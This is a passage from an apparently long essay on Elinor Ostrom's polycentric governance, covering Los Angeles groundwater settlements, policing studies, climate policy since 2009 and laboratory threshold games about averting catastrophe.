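| | Raymond Basin | West Basin | Central Basin |
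|---|---|---|---|
| Surface area | 40 square miles | 170 square miles | 277 square miles |
| Users | 32 parties | about 500 parties | about 750 well owners |
| Start of lawsuit | 1937 | 1945 | 1962 |
| Final judgment | 1944 | 1961 | 1965 |
| Cut in pumping | about 25% | about 30% | 20% |
| Cost of settlement | about $300,000 | about $3 million | about $450,000 |

### Watching the wells and holding back the sea

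In each basin, the court appointed the state's water department as watermaster, an official monitor. Every user reports how much it has pumped, and the watermaster checks the meters and publishes everyone's figures each year. The users pay two-thirds of the cost and can ask the court to appoint a different watermaster.

The watermaster preferred to publish the facts and leave any lawsuit to the users. When the Moneta Water Company pumped more than its share in the early years of the West Basin agreement, the watermaster spent several pages of his annual report on the violation, and the company soon began to comply. By 1990 the three agreements had been running for more than a century combined, and Ostrom found that violations had been insignificant.

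Cutting pumping was not enough to save West Basin, so its users also had to put water back. The 1961 judgment allowed more than twice the safe yield the engineers had calculated, although Blomquist and Ostrom described the cuts as bringing pumping down to the safe yield. In 1955 the users helped draft a state law that let residents create a district to tax pumping and refill the basins. West Basin's users worried that Central Basin's larger population would outvote them in a joint district, but they agreed to one because water flowed between the basins and a single district would be cheaper to run. Voters approved it by about four to one in November 1959.

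The new district had a staff of two and relied on other public agencies for most of the work. It bought imported water from the region's wholesaler, the Metropolitan Water District. The county's flood control agency spread some of it over gravel inland and injected the rest through a line of wells along the coast, where it formed an underground barrier against seawater. When the wholesaler decided to raise its prices in 1966, the district turned to the county's sanitation agency for treated wastewater. By 1987 the wastewater cost $8 an acre-foot, compared with $153 for imported water.

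Ostrom concluded that the basins had no central owner or regulator, and that their institutions met all eight of her design principles. The arrangements have lasted, and by 2019, according to Nordman, pumping in West Basin was within the safe yield engineers had set in 1952.

### Mojave: the same tools without an agreement

The Mojave area, in the desert northeast of Los Angeles, had access to the same courts and much the same state laws as the West and Central Basins. It also had some of the same expertise, because its water agency was represented by James Krieger, a lawyer who had worked on those basins' cases. In 1966 the agency started a lawsuit to settle water rights across the whole region. The dispute became so bitter that local papers gave it more space than Watergate, and after several recall elections the agency had to suspend the case in 1974.

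One difference between the Mojave area and Los Angeles was the size and variety of the Mojave, which contained fifteen groundwater basins, some connected and some not. The agency there treated them as one and negotiated mainly with the largest users, whereas people around Los Angeles had settled each basin separately and joined them only where the water was connected. The agency also said that overuse was beyond question, although the state's water department had found none in two of the large basins. It pressed for a solution before people agreed on what the problem was, and the users had no voluntary association in which to argue these points out.

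Growth then made the shortage undeniable. According to the Mojave Water Agency, the city of Barstow and a water company sued in May 1990 because rising use upstream threatened their supply. This time more than 200 users accepted a plan for sharing the water, but seven alfalfa and dairy farmers refused to join. The California Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2000 that the plan could not override the farmers' older rights, according to the California Planning & Development Report. The case has remained open, and the agency's lawyers were still filing motions in February 2026 (Mojave Water Agency 2026).

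A court that could force Hawthorne to comply could thus also protect a minority from the majority's bargain. But Szeptycki, Conrad and colleagues argue in *A Flexible Framework or Rigid Doctrine* that the court's rulings up to and including the Mojave decision have left the law rigid and unclear, which makes a full trial slow and expensive.

### Small police departments and large ones

The reformers who wanted a single government for each metropolitan area also wanted to merge its police forces. They assumed that one large department would provide better service at a lower cost than many small ones. In 1970 Ostrom and her colleagues began testing this around Indianapolis. They compared three small towns that had their own police, Beech Grove, Lawrence and Speedway, with nearby neighbourhoods that the Indianapolis police served. The residents and housing were similar, so any difference in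 service was more likely to come from the departments. Interviewers asked people whether they had been victims of crime or had called the police, how quickly officers had arrived and how they rated the service. The small departments did better on most of these measures.

In 1974, Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker similarly compared two poor, mainly Black suburbs of Chicago with similar neighbourhoods in the city. Chicago spent more than ten times as much per resident on policing, yet people in the suburbs reported about equally good service. Researchers also compared departments in St. Louis, Grand Rapids and Nashville. No large department in these studies did better overall than small ones serving similar neighbourhoods.

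Critics also objected that having many departments would lead them to duplicate each other's work. Ostrom and her colleagues rarely found such duplication in the 80 metropolitan areas they studied. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments got more done with the same resources than the most efficient ones in areas with few. But areas were more efficient when only a few organizations handled radio communications and crime laboratory work. Patrol officers benefit from knowing a neighbourhood well, while a laboratory needs enough cases to justify the cost of its equipment.

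The researchers could not assign police departments to towns at random, and people who choose to live in a small town may be easier to protect or please. Even so, the studies are good evidence that merging departments does not reliably improve policing. They are weaker evidence about shared dangers, because a bad police department mostly harms the residents it serves, whereas a city that pumps too much groundwater can ruin its neighbours' wells. The departments in each state also enforced the same criminal law and sent suspects to courts they did not control.

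### How much depended on the state?

In *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, published after Ostrom's death, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2014) argues that Ostrom never saw state action as a threat to local self-government, and that complex problems often require it. Mansbridge identifies four things the state can do, and the state did all four in the Los Angeles basins.

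The state can threaten to impose a solution if the parties fail to agree. West Basin's users bargained seriously once they knew a judge might order a two-thirds cut. The state can also supply fairly neutral facts, which matters because people tend to believe whatever suits them, as the inland users did about the salty wells. Its courts and laws can make it easier for people to negotiate agreements that others will have to honour. It can also help monitor these agreements and punish those who break them, as the watermaster and the courts did.

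Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University agreed that the state had helped in these ways, but they argued that it had not directed the water users. In Ostrom's words, the users "used public arenas to impose constraints on themselves". They worked out the cuts, wrote the agreements and designed the replenishment district, while the judges mostly approved what they had negotiated. Mojave supports this view, because its users had the same state's support and still failed for decades. But Ostrom admitted that it is often hard to tell a government that regulates people from one that gives them the means to regulate themselves.

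Under a California law passed in 2014, local agencies must bring overused groundwater basins into balance, and the state can step in if they don't. The threat of state intervention gives agencies a reason to act, but disputes can still drag on. In Las Posas Valley, northwest of Los Angeles, landowners sued in 2018 after their local agency imposed new measures. Downey Brand's *Second District Court of Appeal Affirms Judgment in California's First Comprehensive Groundwater* (2026) reports that an appeal court upheld the resulting judgment only in March 2026.

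Mansbridge and the Bloomington scholars agree that the basins needed a backing authority, and the evidence supports them. Pasadena sued after failing to get a voluntary agreement. Hawthorne ignored seven years of persuasion and gave in only to a court. Most users obeyed without punishment, as the California Water Service Company did without even signing, but they knew the others would probably have to obey too. This authority was still very different from Hobbes's Leviathan, because the law bound the judges, who could rule against the majority, and no single office ran the basins.

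No such authority exists above countries. Mansbridge concludes that for problems such as global warming, people must build institutions to do the state's four jobs while keeping the local knowledge and commitment that make cooperation work. Countries can set up a panel to gather facts or a forum for negotiation without giving anyone power over them, but threatening a holdout is much harder without that power. In West Basin, the other pumpers could wait without much harm while the lawsuit went on, because Hawthorne's extra pumping came to less than 4% of the total and the seawater was advancing slowly.

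## Climate change: Ostrom's argument of 2009 and the record since

No court can make a country burn less coal the way a judge made Hawthorne pump less water. Governments had been trying to negotiate emission cuts for almost twenty years when Elinor Ostrom wrote *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* for the World Bank in 2009. More than 180 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries. The United States had not, and the others disagreed about how much to cut and who should pay. Many experts concluded that the world needed a stronger global agreement. Ostrom feared that an agreement would come too late to prevent disaster, and thought that households, cities, states and groups of countries should start cutting emissions without one.

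### The case for starting without a global agreement

According to Olson's theory of collective action, a group as large as humanity will not act to keep the climate stable unless an authority compels it, and because the harm is global, that authority must be global too. Ostrom admitted that on the surface the theory fits climate change exactly. Millions of people decide independently how to travel and heat their homes, most without discussing it with each other, and no higher authority enforces a limit on their emissions.

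Her objection was that the theory has a poor record. It predicts well how firms behave in competitive markets. But in the field studies and experiments that she had reviewed with Amy Poteete and Marco Janssen, a surprisingly large number of people cooperated when the theory said they would not. They were more likely to do so under these conditions:

- Many of those affected agree that they need to change and see the outcome as a joint responsibility.
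- They get reliable and frequent information about the problem.
- They know who else has agreed to change, and that someone is checking.
- At least some of them can talk to each other.

The evidence shows that cooperation without a sovereign is possible, but not that it is likely among nearly 200 countries. Most of it came from small and medium-sized groups, and Ostrom wrote that a shared forest or fishery is obviously much easier to manage than the atmosphere.

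Ostrom argued that cutting emissions brings benefits at every scale. A family that insulates its house spends less on heating, and a city with less traffic has cleaner air. American metropolitan areas reduced fine-particle pollution by a third between 1979 and 2000, which added about four months to the average life, and some of the same measures also reduced greenhouse gases. In 2008 the city of Berkeley, California, offered to pay for solar panels and let owners repay the money over 20 years through their property tax. Residents applied for all $1.5 million of the available funding within ten minutes.

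Suppose cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs a city $40 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, of which only $1 would have fallen on the city. The city will wait for others to act. If the same measure also saves it $50 in fuel and hospital bills, it gains by acting even if nobody else does. If the saving is only $20, the city again loses by acting alone. Local benefits can therefore justify the easier cuts, but not all the cuts needed to limit climate change. Some measures also bring local benefits without helping the climate. A filter on a coal plant, for example, removes soot but not carbon dioxide.

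Berkeley's scheme also depended on national institutions. In 2010 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of the American mortgage market, objected that the city's claim on a house came before theirs, and many similar programmes stopped.

Ostrom then gave examples of large authorities managing fisheries badly. The European Union decides fishing policy centrally, and in 2003 about 22% of the catch from the stocks it managed came from stocks too small to fish sustainably. It set a quota for eastern Baltic cod for 2007 although its scientific advisers had urged it to allow no catch that year. In Canada, local fishers warned in the late 1980s that the northern cod stock was close to collapse. The government relied on its own model, which was wrong, and the stock collapsed in 1992.

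One of her examples was the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism. Under it, a developing country that built a wind farm instead of a coal plant could sell credits for the avoided emissions to industrialised countries. A large share of the credits were for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas produced as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Destroying it would have cost about €100 million, but the credits brought in more than €4.7 billion. According to the researchers Ostrom cited, some manufacturers produced more of the gas so that they could sell credits for destroying it.

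These cases show that large authorities make large mistakes, but not that smaller ones would have done better. Newfoundland's fishers understood the cod better than Ottawa did, but without a national government they could not have kept foreign trawlers off the fishing grounds. The HFC-23 scandal arguably supports stronger supervision, because buyer and seller both gained from a false credit and the officials overseeing the trade failed to stop it. Ostrom drew a modest conclusion, writing that good policies and disasters have come from every scale.

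Finally, Ostrom argued that nobody knows enough about the causes of emissions to work out the best policy in advance. If many places try different policies, measure the results and compare them, they should find the good ones sooner than a single global programme would. She accepted that every policy can go wrong, but held that "without trial and error, learning cannot occur". The argument assumes that people can notice a failure in time and survive it, which is usually true of a city's solar loans but may not be true of some uses of AI.

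### What Ostrom conceded

Ostrom accepted that four common complaints about local climate policies describe real problems. The best known is leakage, the shift of an activity to places that do not restrict it. Suppose a carbon price leads a European cement plant to produce less and emit 100 tonnes less carbon dioxide. If a plant in North Africa takes over some of the orders and emits 30 tonnes more, the leakage rate is 30% and the real saving is 70 tonnes. If the second plant is dirty enough, the policy can raise total emissions. Leakage can also work through prices. Protecting one forest makes timber scarcer and more expensive, which gives people elsewhere a reason to cut down their own forests.

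Inconsistent policies are another problem, because a company that has developed a cleaner boiler may be able to sell it only in the few regions whose rules suit it, and may not recover the cost of its research. Free riding also remains, and Ostrom noted that many governments and firms were rapidly increasing their emissions with no policy to reduce them. She added that some may have been using the real dispute over historical responsibility as an excuse.

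Someone has to certify that a project has reduced emissions, and certifiers can be incompetent or have an interest in approving it. In a sample of 93 projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, most of the consultants lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each case. In 2024 Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed studies of projects that had issued almost a billion tonnes of carbon credits, and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions.

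Ostrom argued that acting at many levels while negotiations continued would be better than only negotiating. Her criticism of large authorities was "not meant to challenge the need for global policies", a point overlooked by people who cite the paper as a case against global agreements. She also acknowledged that existing local efforts fell short of what scientists thought necessary, and that nobody could expect an effective polycentric system in the near future.

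### Paris: pledges and reviews without a judge

The Paris Agreement of 2015 came closer to Ostrom's approach than Kyoto had. Each country writes its own pledge, reports on its progress and is supposed to submit a stronger pledge every five years. Countries also review their collective progress every five years. Their shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C, but nobody can punish a country for pledging little or for breaking its pledge.

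Carbon markets, development banks, city alliances and separate deals on particular gases operate alongside the agreement. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with none ranked above the others.

Tandon and Keating (2025) reported in *UNEP* that about 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new climate pledges. By October 2026, around two-thirds had submitted one. That month, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compared the pledges with what the temperature goal requires, and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints its summary.

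| Cut in global emissions from the 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries keep all their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| To stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| To return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot | 18% | 45% |

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even if countries keep their more ambitious pledges, which depend partly on foreign aid, emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the path back to 1.5°C. UNEP concluded that countries can no longer keep warming within 1.5°C, and that on the best remaining path it would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives UNEP's estimates of warming over the whole century as 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies.

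The reviews publish figures that let everyone see who is falling behind, which was part of the watermaster's job in the Los Angeles basins. But a company that the watermaster criticised knew that its neighbours could take it to court, while a government that receives an unfavourable review of its climate policy risks only its reputation and the support of its voters.

The annual UN conferences still work by consensus, so a minority can block a decision. The one in Antalya in November 2026 was the longest ever and ended without its planned "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the text, which contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for an advocacy group, Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for threatening to walk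 out. They say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a goal of supplying 35% of the world's final energy use as electricity by 2035. This is roughly what Ostrom hoped for, with a willing group moving ahead while the full assembly was deadlocked. The goal's effect on emissions will depend on whether the signatories act on it and whether the electricity is clean.

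### Carbon markets in Europe and the north-eastern United States

Carbon markets provide the best measurements of what action below the global level has achieved. The EU's market began in 2005 and covered around 10,000 power stations and industrial plants when Ostrom wrote about it. The EU caps their total emissions and issues a matching number of allowances, each of which permits one tonne of emissions. A plant that emits more than its allowances cover must buy extra ones from others. If it doesn't, it owes a penalty of at least €100 a tonne and still has to supply the missing allowances.

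The first version of the EU's emissions trading system worked badly because governments issued more allowances than plants needed, and in 2007 the price fell almost to zero. A second surplus kept allowances cheap for most of the 2010s. The EU eventually withdrew many of them from the market, and by 2022 the price was around €80. The EU learned by trial and error, but this took well over a decade.

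Allowances reduced emissions somewhat even when they were cheap. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the EU's carbon market had prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions over those years. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared regulated plants in four countries with similar unregulated ones, and found that regulation had reduced emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012 without harming profits or employment.

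In 2009, ten north-eastern states started the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a smaller carbon market for power plants. They also began with too many allowances, partly because cheap natural gas was already replacing coal, and they lowered the cap by 45% for 2014. Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff calculated in 2015 that the region's emissions would have been 24% higher without the programme. Higher emissions in neighbouring states offset some of this reduction. Harrison Fell and Maniloff found in 2018 that coal plants inside the region had run less while gas plants in those neighbouring states had run more, and their estimates imply a leakage rate of about a half. Gas produces much less carbon dioxide than coal for the same electricity, so total emissions still fell.

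The broadest recent evaluation is a 2024 review by Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues, who combined the evidence on 21 carbon-pricing schemes. At least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21%. The range fell to between 4% and 15% after the reviewers allowed for journals' tendency to publish striking results. These reductions are worthwhile but small compared with the 45% cut that the path back to 1.5°C requires in ten years.

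Both markets are only partly examples of governance without a sovereign. Globally, the EU and the north-eastern states are separate centres that started without waiting for others. But inside each market, a government sets a limit and can punish a plant that ignores it, so a power company can't opt out as Hawthorne tried to do. States can still leave the north-eastern market. New Jersey left at the end of 2011 and rejoined in 2020, while Virginia joined in 2021 and left at the end of 2023.

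### Charging for carbon at the border

European industry warned from the start that it would lose business to countries without a carbon price. The evidence so far suggests that little production has moved. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues, for example, found that French manufacturers in the EU carbon market had cut their emissions by 14% to 16%, with no sign that they had shifted emissions abroad. But allowances were cheap in the years studied, and the EU gave the most exposed industries many of theirs free, so the finding may not hold if the price is high and no allowances are free.

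In 2014, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 studies that used economic models to predict leakage. When only some countries restrict emissions, the predicted leakage is usually between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. If those countries also charge for the carbon in their imports, the average falls to 6%.

The EU now has such a charge. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed an amount linked to the EU's carbon price, which they will start paying in 2027 by buying certificates. The EU will withdraw the free allowances for these industries by 2034. Nobody can yet measure how much leakage the charge prevents.

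The charge gives other countries a reason to act even though no world authority compels them. If a steelmaker has already paid a carbon price at home, the EU deducts it from the bill. A government whose steelmakers sell to Europe can therefore either let the EU collect the money or collect it itself by introducing a carbon price. Like West Basin's contingent contract, the charge gives some protection to those who cut back first.

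The charge is also much less consensual than West Basin's bargain, because the EU wrote the rules for its own market and foreign producers had no vote on them. Many developing countries objected in Antalya to what they call unilateral trade measures, according to Chatterjee and Kung. They argue that rich countries, which caused much of the problem, are passing the cost to poorer ones. The charge affects steel that goes to Europe, but not steel for a bridge in India or coal power for Indian homes. A producer with several plants can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

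### Cities that copy one another

Eighteen large cities sent representatives to London in 2005 to compare their climate policies. They looked closely at London's congestion charge, a daily fee for driving in the centre. Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, uses the charge to show how local experiments spread. Stockholm and Milan introduced charges after watching London's. New York's mayor proposed one in 2007, but the city needed state and federal approval, and the state legislature blocked it. Drivers there did not start paying until January 2025, and the federal government tried to cancel the charge the next month.

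The London meeting grew into C40, an alliance of large cities. Its effect on emissions is harder to establish than a carbon market's. In 2020 Angel Hsu and colleagues examined 1,066 members of a similar European network, the Covenant of Mayors, and found that about 60% were on track to meet their 2020 targets. The network may not have caused this progress, because cities that join are probably keener than average to cut emissions, and a city's emissions also fall when the national grid uses less coal, regardless of the city's own policies.

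The cities' own figures are another weak point, because comparing experiments is of little use if the participants measure their results in different ways. In 2021, Kevin Gurney and colleagues compared the emissions reported by 48 American cities with independent estimates. The cities had underreported their emissions by 18% on average, although some had overreported them. Ostrom had warned that critics were already questioning some cities' claims.

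### The United States as a holdout

Cole thinks Ostrom never fully explained why a polycentric approach should work better, and offers trust as the explanation. People who talk regularly can make small commitments and check that the other side has kept them. Those who keep their word gain a reputation for it, which makes larger commitments possible. UN conferences are poor places to build trust because they involve thousands of people and negotiators have to make concessions in public, so small groups meeting in private may do better.

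His main example is a working group that the United States and China set up in April 2013. Two months later the two countries agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, a family of gases that mattered little to either economy. In November 2014, after nine months of quiet talks among officials, their presidents announced a much larger deal. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak by 2030. The deal put pressure on other countries and helped prepare the way for the Paris Agreement a year later.

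Cole also warned that an election could reverse the American promise, and one did. The officials who had built trust with their Chinese counterparts could not bind the next president, and Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in his first term. President Biden rejoined, and Trump announced that the country would withdraw again on his first day back in office in January 2025. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), and the country is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027. In 2025 its emissions were still less than a fifth below the 2005 level.

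This is free riding on a scale that Ostrom's villages never faced. It is also a bigger problem than Hawthorne was for West Basin, since the United States produces roughly a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases. A year before the latest report, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges. The estimate is now 2.6°C, largely because the American pledge no longer counts. Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) gives the increase as 0.1°C, measured from the top of the earlier range, and Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026) gives it as 0.3°C, measured from the bottom.

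A polycentric system is supposed to keep working when one centre fails, and to some extent this one has. No other large emitter has followed the United States out of the agreement, and California and the north-eastern states still have their carbon markets. Nathan Hultman and colleagues estimated in 2020 how far American states, cities and companies could reduce the country's emissions by themselves. Their existing commitments would bring emissions to 25% below the 2005 level by 2030, and a much wider effort would bring them to 37% below. Adding strong federal policy would bring them to 49% below. Local governments can thus make up for only part of what a national government refuses to do.

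### What slowed the growth of emissions

Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, but by only 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If they had grown at the old rate for the nine years to 2025, they would have reached about 63 billion tonnes, roughly 5 billion more than they did. UNEP reported in 2025 that the Paris Agreement had played a key role in lowering the expected temperature and encouraging renewable energy (Balkan Green Energy News, *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*, 2025).

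It is hard to say how much of the slowdown Paris caused, because the period includes a pandemic and slower growth in China, and we can't observe the same years without the agreement. National laws seem to have reduced emissions far more than local experiments. In a 2020 study of climate laws in 133 countries, Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser found that each new law reduced a country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. Together the laws prevented an estimated 5.9 billion tonnes of emissions in 2016 alone. Bayer and Aklin's figure for the European market is equivalent to about 0.13 billion tonnes a year. The two studies used different methods, and countries that pass climate laws may differ in other ways from those that don't, but the gap is very large.

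Cheap solar power complicates the comparison. UNEP notes that solar and wind have grown faster since 2015 than the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Many countries now build them because they cost less than coal, which was not the result of a plan in any climate treaty. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet traces the technology from American research through early Japanese markets and generous German subsidies to mass production in China. Each government had its own reasons, such as energy security or the hope of a new export industry.

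Solar power supports part of Ostrom's argument, because a series of governments achieved something none of them could have planned alone. But they did it by competing as well as by learning from each other, and trust played little part. The benefit also spread in the opposite way to leakage. When German households paid for expensive panels through their electricity bills, they helped bring down the price for people in India and Kenya, who had not agreed to anything. A polycentric system is good at problems where one success anywhere can help everyone.

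Restraining emissions is harder. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion, and warming depends on the total. Cheap solar panels make it easier to build fewer coal plants, but someone still has to close the existing ones.

Andrew Jordan, Dave Huitema and colleagues, who are among the scholars most sympathetic to Ostrom's ideas, tested them in *Governing Climate Change* (2018) and drew cautious conclusions. They looked for signs that local action starts by itself; that governments and firms adjust to one another, experiment and build trust; and that all this works better under shared overarching rules. They found many initiatives, but much less evidence of how far these had reduced emissions. They also found that national governments still matter a great deal, both because they make policy and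 because they support what cities and companies do.

### Power and the price of learning slowly

In *The Black Box of Power in Polycentric Environmental Governance* (2019), Tiffany Morrison and colleagues make the more basic criticism that scholars who admire polycentric systems pay too little attention to who has power in them. Some participants have formal authority to write the rules, some have discretion in applying them, and some can influence how everyone else understands the problem.

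An American president can cancel a pledge that other countries relied on when they made theirs. European officials gave industries more free allowances than they needed. Oil-producing countries helped keep UN climate decisions from calling for a move away from fossil fuels as a whole until 2023, almost three decades after the first conference. Experiments and conversation should gradually correct failures like these if they come from ignorance or mistrust, but more information may change nothing if someone profits from the failure, as the fishers of Mawelle discovered when officials kept registering new nets.

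Ostrom's defenders can answer that a world authority would not abolish this kind of power. Oil producers would need to capture only one institution instead of hundreds, and a hostile government in control of it could weaken climate policy everywhere. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, it could not repeal Europe's carbon market. This is a good argument against concentrating power, but it leaves open how a polycentric system would bring the holdout back.

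Delay is also a problem for polycentric governance. UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at current rates add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Countries make new Paris pledges every five years, so a round that fails to cut emissions adds about that much warming. Returning to 1.5°C already requires removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, with methods that nobody has yet used near that scale.

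Trial and error can still work under these conditions, though with increasing harm the longer it takes, as long as the damage grows gradually with each tonne emitted. But ice sheets and ocean currents could change irreversibly beyond some level of warming, and scientists do not know exactly what that level is.

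## Laboratory games in which a group must avert a catastrophe

Not knowing how much warming is dangerous makes planning harder and may also weaken the reason to cooperate. Researchers study this effect with threshold games. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The members keep what they have left if the fund reaches a target, but they all lose money if it falls short. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised the game in 2008 as a model of climate change, but its rules fit any danger that a group can avert only if its members together do enough.

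### When everyone knows the threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. Ten cost €0.10 each and represented ordinary ways of cutting emissions. The other ten cost €1.00 each and represented machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Every player started with €11, enough to buy all 20. Every member of the group received €0.05 for each chip the group bought, but if the group bought fewer than 150, each player lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would end up in debt.

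Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw the pledges, but nobody had to keep them.

Suppose each player buys 15 chips for €6, leaving €5. The group's 150 chips pay each player €7.50, so everyone ends up with €12.50 on top of the €20. A player who buys nothing keeps €11 and collects €6.75 from the other players' 135 chips, but loses €15 and ends up with €2.75 beyond the €20. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip does even worse, saving €1 but losing €15.05. As long as the others buy 15, nobody can gain by buying fewer.

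In the herding game, a herder gained by overgrazing whatever the neighbour did. Here the players have no reason to cheat if they trust each other. They can still fail, because one person can supply at most 20 of the 150 chips needed, so a player who expects the others to buy none has no reason to buy any. But they can solve this problem by exchanging believable promises, even with no one to enforce them.

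In the experiment, 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. Ten of the 20 faced an uncertain loss of €10 to €20, and all ten avoided it, which makes sense because even €10 is far more than a player could save by holding back a chip. Of the players, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Each of the two failures was due to one player who bought far fewer than pledged.

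### When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200

The other 20 groups did not know the threshold. After they had bought their chips, a computerised wheel picked a number between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely.

Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to a player who stands to lose €15. With the usual €0.05 payment added, each of the ten players, including the buyer, gains €0.20 from the chip, or €2.00 in total. An expensive chip costs €1.00, so buying one leaves the group €1.00 better off and the buyer €0.80 worse off.

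The group would do best by buying all 200 chips, which would leave each player with €10. But a player who held back the ten expensive chips while the others bought all of theirs would end up with an expected €18, and the others with €8. Every player has the same temptation. Once the total is down to 100 chips, even the cheap ones lose money, because a total below 100 is certain to fail and each chip costs €0.10 but returns only €0.05. Purely selfish players would therefore buy nothing, which is the same dilemma the herders face.

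None of these 20 groups avoided the loss. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance. The other four still faced a risk of 80% to 93%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. On average, a group proposed a target of about 167 chips, pledged 157 and bought 79. About four in five players bought fewer than they had pledged, and many admitted afterwards that they had pledged to encourage the others. Like the groups' average pledge, the Paris pledges fall short of the goal that countries set themselves.

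The players were less selfish than the theory predicted. More than a third of them bought only the ten cheap chips, and about 30% bought no chips. Most of the players who contributed therefore bought none of the expensive chips.

### How narrow the uncertainty must be

The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can cope with. If the threshold lies within a range of R chips, each extra chip lowers the risk by 1/R and is worth €15/R + €0.05 to its buyer. That is at least the €1.00 price only if R is 15.8 or less. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with ranges wider and narrower than this, all centred on 150. Their figures for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 figures, so both sets probably come from the same groups.

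| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none | 18% |

Cooperation broke down when uncertainty about the threshold rose from five chips either way to ten, or from roughly 3% to 7% of the threshold. Climate scientists' estimates of such thresholds are far less precise. One well-known estimate put the level of carbon dioxide that would destabilise the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million.

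But the dividing line depends on the sums of money in the game. If each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the expensive chips would have been worth buying even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. A government that expected a catastrophe to destroy its country could therefore have good reason to take costly precautions without knowing where the threshold was, provided it believed in the danger and expected enough other governments to act. The experiments did not test losses that large.

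Barrett and Dannenberg describe the loss as a punishment imposed by nature. When everyone knows the threshold, this punishment enforces the agreement as Hobbes's sovereign would, because anyone who breaks it suffers. When the threshold is very uncertain, a single breach probably changes nothing, so the fear of catastrophe is a weak deterrent. They propose that countries create a punishment of their own. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. If losing the trade costs more than complying, each country will want to join as long as it expects the others to. The treaty created this incentive without a world authority, although it needed members whose trade was worth having.

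### Warnings that come halfway through

Better science could narrow the range of possible thresholds before the real one is crossed. For example, a climate system close to tipping may recover more slowly from small disturbances, which would give an early warning. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied such warnings in a game where players learned more about the threshold halfway through. A warning that cut the uncertainty by 70% had no effect, but one that cut it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss.

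Scientists may also discover that the threshold is closer than they thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, studied this situation with 750 adults in Britain, who played online in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and could give 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining tokens. The players made proposals and pledges at the start and again halfway through, and saw what everyone gave in each round.

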